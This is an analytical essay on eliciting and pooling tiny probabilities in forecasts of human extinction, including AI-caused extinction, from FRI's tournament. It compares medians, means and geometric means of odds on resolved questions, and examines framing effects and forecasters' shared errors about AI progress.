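The public survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament is the most striking evidence that the tiny probabilities people give depend on how they are asked. FRI first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed them ten events with known chances and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

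| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages, published | Median in odds, published | Fall, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | by a factor of 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | by a factor of 600,000 |

In FRI's report, 1 in 30 million is the figure for extinction caused by AI, though some accounts of the experiment give it as the figure for extinction from any cause.

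Both medians in odds are slightly lower than the chance of a newborn becoming president, the least likely of the three examples above. Respondents may have picked the least likely example and answered slightly below it. If so, they anchored on that example, much as they may have anchored on ordinary percentages such as 1% or 5% in their first answers.

The ratio between the two medians changed much less than the medians themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. These respondents seem to have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost none of how large either number should be. That is a reason to trust the order of small answers more than their size, and so to prefer the median to the geometric mean of odds.

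The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the fall. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this. One thought that a list of very rare events would lower answers more than the format would. Another expected the fall to persist even with hardly any examples, because people mostly encounter "one in X" in connection with lotteries and other long shots, while everyday percentages tend to describe events like election wins.

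The first reader proposed a replication to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The first group should give lower answers if the rare examples are responsible, and the second group should if the odds format is responsible.

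Neither version of the survey shows the true risk. Seeing some real frequencies just before answering doesn't by itself make the respondents' lower answers more accurate, since none of those frequencies has anything to do with extinction.

### Whether experts' small answers are any steadier

The survey also can't show how the tournament's participants would have reacted to the same change, but they had their own anchors. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought many others had taken an estimate of about 10% in the documentation as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to go above it. Such an anchor could have affected the experts' answers too, though nobody has shown that it did.

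FRI thinks forecasters' skill with tiny probabilities should be measured. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that researchers have known for decades that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A forecaster's answer could therefore be too low or too high depending on how long they have been thinking about the event.

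FRI planned to test whether well-paid top forecasters can judge such events without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgements are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. It was also trying out comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning.

Morris also reports that some people would treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%, as a precaution, because forecasters might be unable to tell the two apart. Replacing the six zeros in the table's example with 0.001% would give the superforecasters a pooled forecast of about 0.14%. But this rule is meant to guard against catastrophic mistakes, and it isn't evidence that the six people believed 0.001%.

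A commenter under Morris's post thinks, by contrast, that people overstate tiny probabilities much more often than they understate them. People who believe 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, he argues, because they so rarely think about anything less likely. If he is right, the small positive answers overstate what people believe, and a geometric mean of odds calculated without the zeros is too high. He adds that a few understatements wouldn't cause people to undervalue an important risk as long as one uses medians, as the XPT did.

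Forecasters might have given even lower answers if they had taken the definition of extinction literally. Grilo points out in another comment there that reducing the world's population to 5,000 means killing 99.99994% of people, and he guesses that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%.

If all of this affected both groups equally, dividing everyone's odds by the same number, the ratios between the groups' medians and between their geometric means of odds would barely change. Unequal effects could change those ratios far more than any choice of floor. A reader of FRI's announcement imagined that answering in odds would lower superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, both less than the public's fall of nearly six. Applied to the published medians, that would give 0.00038% for the superforecasters and 0.0003% for the AI experts, making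 the experts the less worried group.

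## What resolved questions show about pooling rules

Although forecasts about extinction in 2100 can't be checked yet, pooled forecasts can be scored on questions that have already resolved. Jaime Sevilla considers such scores a stronger reason to use the geometric mean of odds than that rule's consistency under new evidence.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier (quadratic) score and the logarithmic score. Lower is better for both. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

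### The Metaculus test

Sevilla compared pooling rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives his published scores for pools that weight recent forecasts more heavily.

| Pooling rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
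| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from a starting point of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The three simple rules rank in the same order when all forecasts get equal weight. Simon M found the same order in an earlier, similar test on 847 questions. Weighting forecasts by recency matters more than the choice between simple rules. Without it, the log score of the geometric mean of odds worsens by 0.040, nearly twice its lead of 0.022 over the arithmetic mean.

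Other studies give the geometric mean of odds some support. Ville Satopää, Jonathan Baron and four colleagues reported in 2014 that it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters. It did about as well as the arithmetic mean in a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. The probabilities in that experiment ranged from 5% to 95%, where the two rules give similar results.

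Alex Mennen thinks the geometric mean of odds won these tests because the forecasters were underconfident. The geometric mean usually gives an answer further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, which helps when forecasts are too close to 50%. Sevilla's figures mostly support this explanation. With the best extremizing factor for each rule, the geometric mean's lead in log score shrinks from 0.022 to 0.005, so about three quarters of the lead came from giving more extreme answers.

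By Metaculus's own measure, its users were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards. On 330 more recent questions, the geometric mean of odds beat the median by 0.004 in log score, down from 0.010, but it still beat the arithmetic mean by 0.020. If underconfidence fully explained the geometric mean's advantage, its lead over the arithmetic mean should have shrunk too.

The evidence for extremizing is weaker than it looks in the table, because Sevilla chose the factors after seeing the outcomes. An earlier attempt with a factor of 2.5 gave a worse log score than no extremizing. Simon M then chose the factor from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost the same as for the median and the plain geometric mean of odds. The best row in the table also depends on hindsight, because it uses the 36% of these questions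 that resolved "yes", and there is no such share for human extinction.

### Crowds of language models

The arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean of odds in a recent test with AI forecasters. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site. The comparison used the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' training data. The arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.313 on these questions.

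Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25. When a pool does worse than that, moving all its answers part of the way towards 50% always improves its score, so the more cautious rule should do better. The Metaculus crowd was too cautious and these models were too bold, which probably explains much of the reversal. To choose a rule for extinction forecasts on this basis, we would need to know whether the XPT's participants were too cautious or too bold about extinction.

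Sometimes the choice of pooling rule hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that makes ten forecasts for each question, and their mean, trimmed mean and median score about equally well. But repeated forecasts by one system are presumably much closer together than the answers of 88 superforecasters.

Beating a typical individual is also weak evidence for a particular pooling rule. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the arithmetic mean of several forecasts never has a worse Brier or log score than the average score of those forecasts, even if they are all poor. The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee for the Brier score. In the earlier example with experts at 10% and 50%, its Brier score was worse than the experts' average when the event happened.

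### The tournament's own resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that median pooling improved accuracy on these questions. This is evidence for pooling, but choosing among the three pooling rules would also require scores for the other two.

The pooled forecasts showed only weak signs of beating an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, and they didn't beat one that extended current trends. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Low forecasts score well on such questions, but the scores can't show whether the right probability was 1% or 0.001%.

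The resolved questions also give little basis for weighting some forecasters more than others, which the total-probability argument for the arithmetic mean allows. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were nearly equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

### How far extinction is from the questions people score

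Simon M's script, which Sevilla adapted, works with forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so a test on that scale can't show how a pooling rule handles answers of one in a million. If the XPT had raised every answer below 1% to 1%, the superforecasters' median would have been 1% instead of 0.38%, and the gap ratio would have been 3 instead of 7.9.

Research on geopolitical forecasting has a similar limit. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) studied questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and they replaced every answer of exactly 0% with 1%. The same change would move the six superforecasters who gave AI extinction a 0% chance above the median superforecaster's forecast.

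One reader asked Simon M to repeat his test using only questions on which forecasts varied widely. This would be a fairer comparison with the XPT, but very low probabilities would still be hard to test because such events almost never happen.

Suppose that one pooling rule gives 0.4% on every question in a set, another gives 4%, and one of them is right. We need at least 156 independent questions to tell which, with at most a 5% chance of choosing wrongly in either case. With 156, we should expect about 0.6 events if the first rule is right and about six if the second is, so we would choose the second if at least three events happen and the first otherwise.

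The table applies the same standard to other pairs of probabilities. All its figures are calculated.

| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Questions needed | Events expected if the lower is right | Events expected if the higher is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 14 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.4% | 4% | 156 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 6,300 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | about 3 million | 0.03 | 3 |

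Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.1% takes about 40 times as many questions as distinguishing 0.4% from 4%. Both pairs differ by a factor of ten, but the probabilities in the first are 40 times smaller, so it takes 40 times as many questions to produce the same number of events. The last row shows why resolved questions can't settle what number should replace an answer of zero.

These are minimum figures for ideal conditions. Real questions are often related, and two pooling rules don't differ by a factor of ten on every question. The questions would also have to resemble extinction closely enough for a rule's success on them to predict its success on extinction. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour an extinction forecast of 0.4% over one of 4% by only 1.04 to one.

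The Brier score is especially poor at separating small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.4%, someone who answers 4% scores 0.0013 worse on average than someone who answers 0.4%. If the true chance is 0.01% and the answer is 0.1%, the difference is only 0.0000008, about 1,600 times smaller. With the log score, the differences are 0.027 and 0.00067, so the second is only about 40 times smaller. The log score is therefore the better choice for testing pooling rules on rare events, though the test would still need thousands of questions.

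### Errors that everyone shares

Pooling works best on errors that differ from person to person. Satopää and colleagues separate random error, or noise, from bias, which pushes forecasts in the same direction. They find that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. They expect medians and trimmed means to work mainly the same way, since these also estimate the centre of the answers.

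The XPT's participants seem to have shared an error about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). It also reports the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcome at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

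| Outcome | Superforecasters, published | Domain experts, published | Ratio, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Any average of the two groups' forecasts for the olympiad lies between 2.3% and 8.6%. Extremizing that average, which means pushing it away from 50%, would lower it and increase the error.

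If the four outcomes were independent yes-or-no events, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to one in favour of the experts' forecasts. They aren't independent, because faster general progress in language models made all four more likely. The olympiad alone gives only 3.7 to one. Even a strong result would favour one group's view of AI progress over the other's, but it wouldn't show which pooling rule to use within either group.

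An earlier contest had a similar outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, with superforecasters off by the widest margins.

Two groups that share an error can both be badly wrong while the gap between them stays nearly the same. Suppose that everyone's odds of AI extinction should be five times as high. Each person's log-odds are then too low by the same amount, and so are the median and mean of each group's log-odds. Correcting the error would raise the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to 1.9% and the experts' from 3% to 13.4%, but the gap ratio would fall only from 7.9 to 7.2. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities would also be too low, by a factor of somewhat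 less than five because high probabilities have less room to rise.

That factor of five is invented, and participants who underestimated AI's test scores didn't necessarily underestimate its danger. Someone can expect very capable systems and still think extinction unlikely, as the sceptics in FRI's later project did. The participants also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

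In Steinhardt's contest, machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. People who forecast AI benchmarks can learn from a shared error within a year or so, but those who forecast extinction by 2100 won't get comparable feedback.
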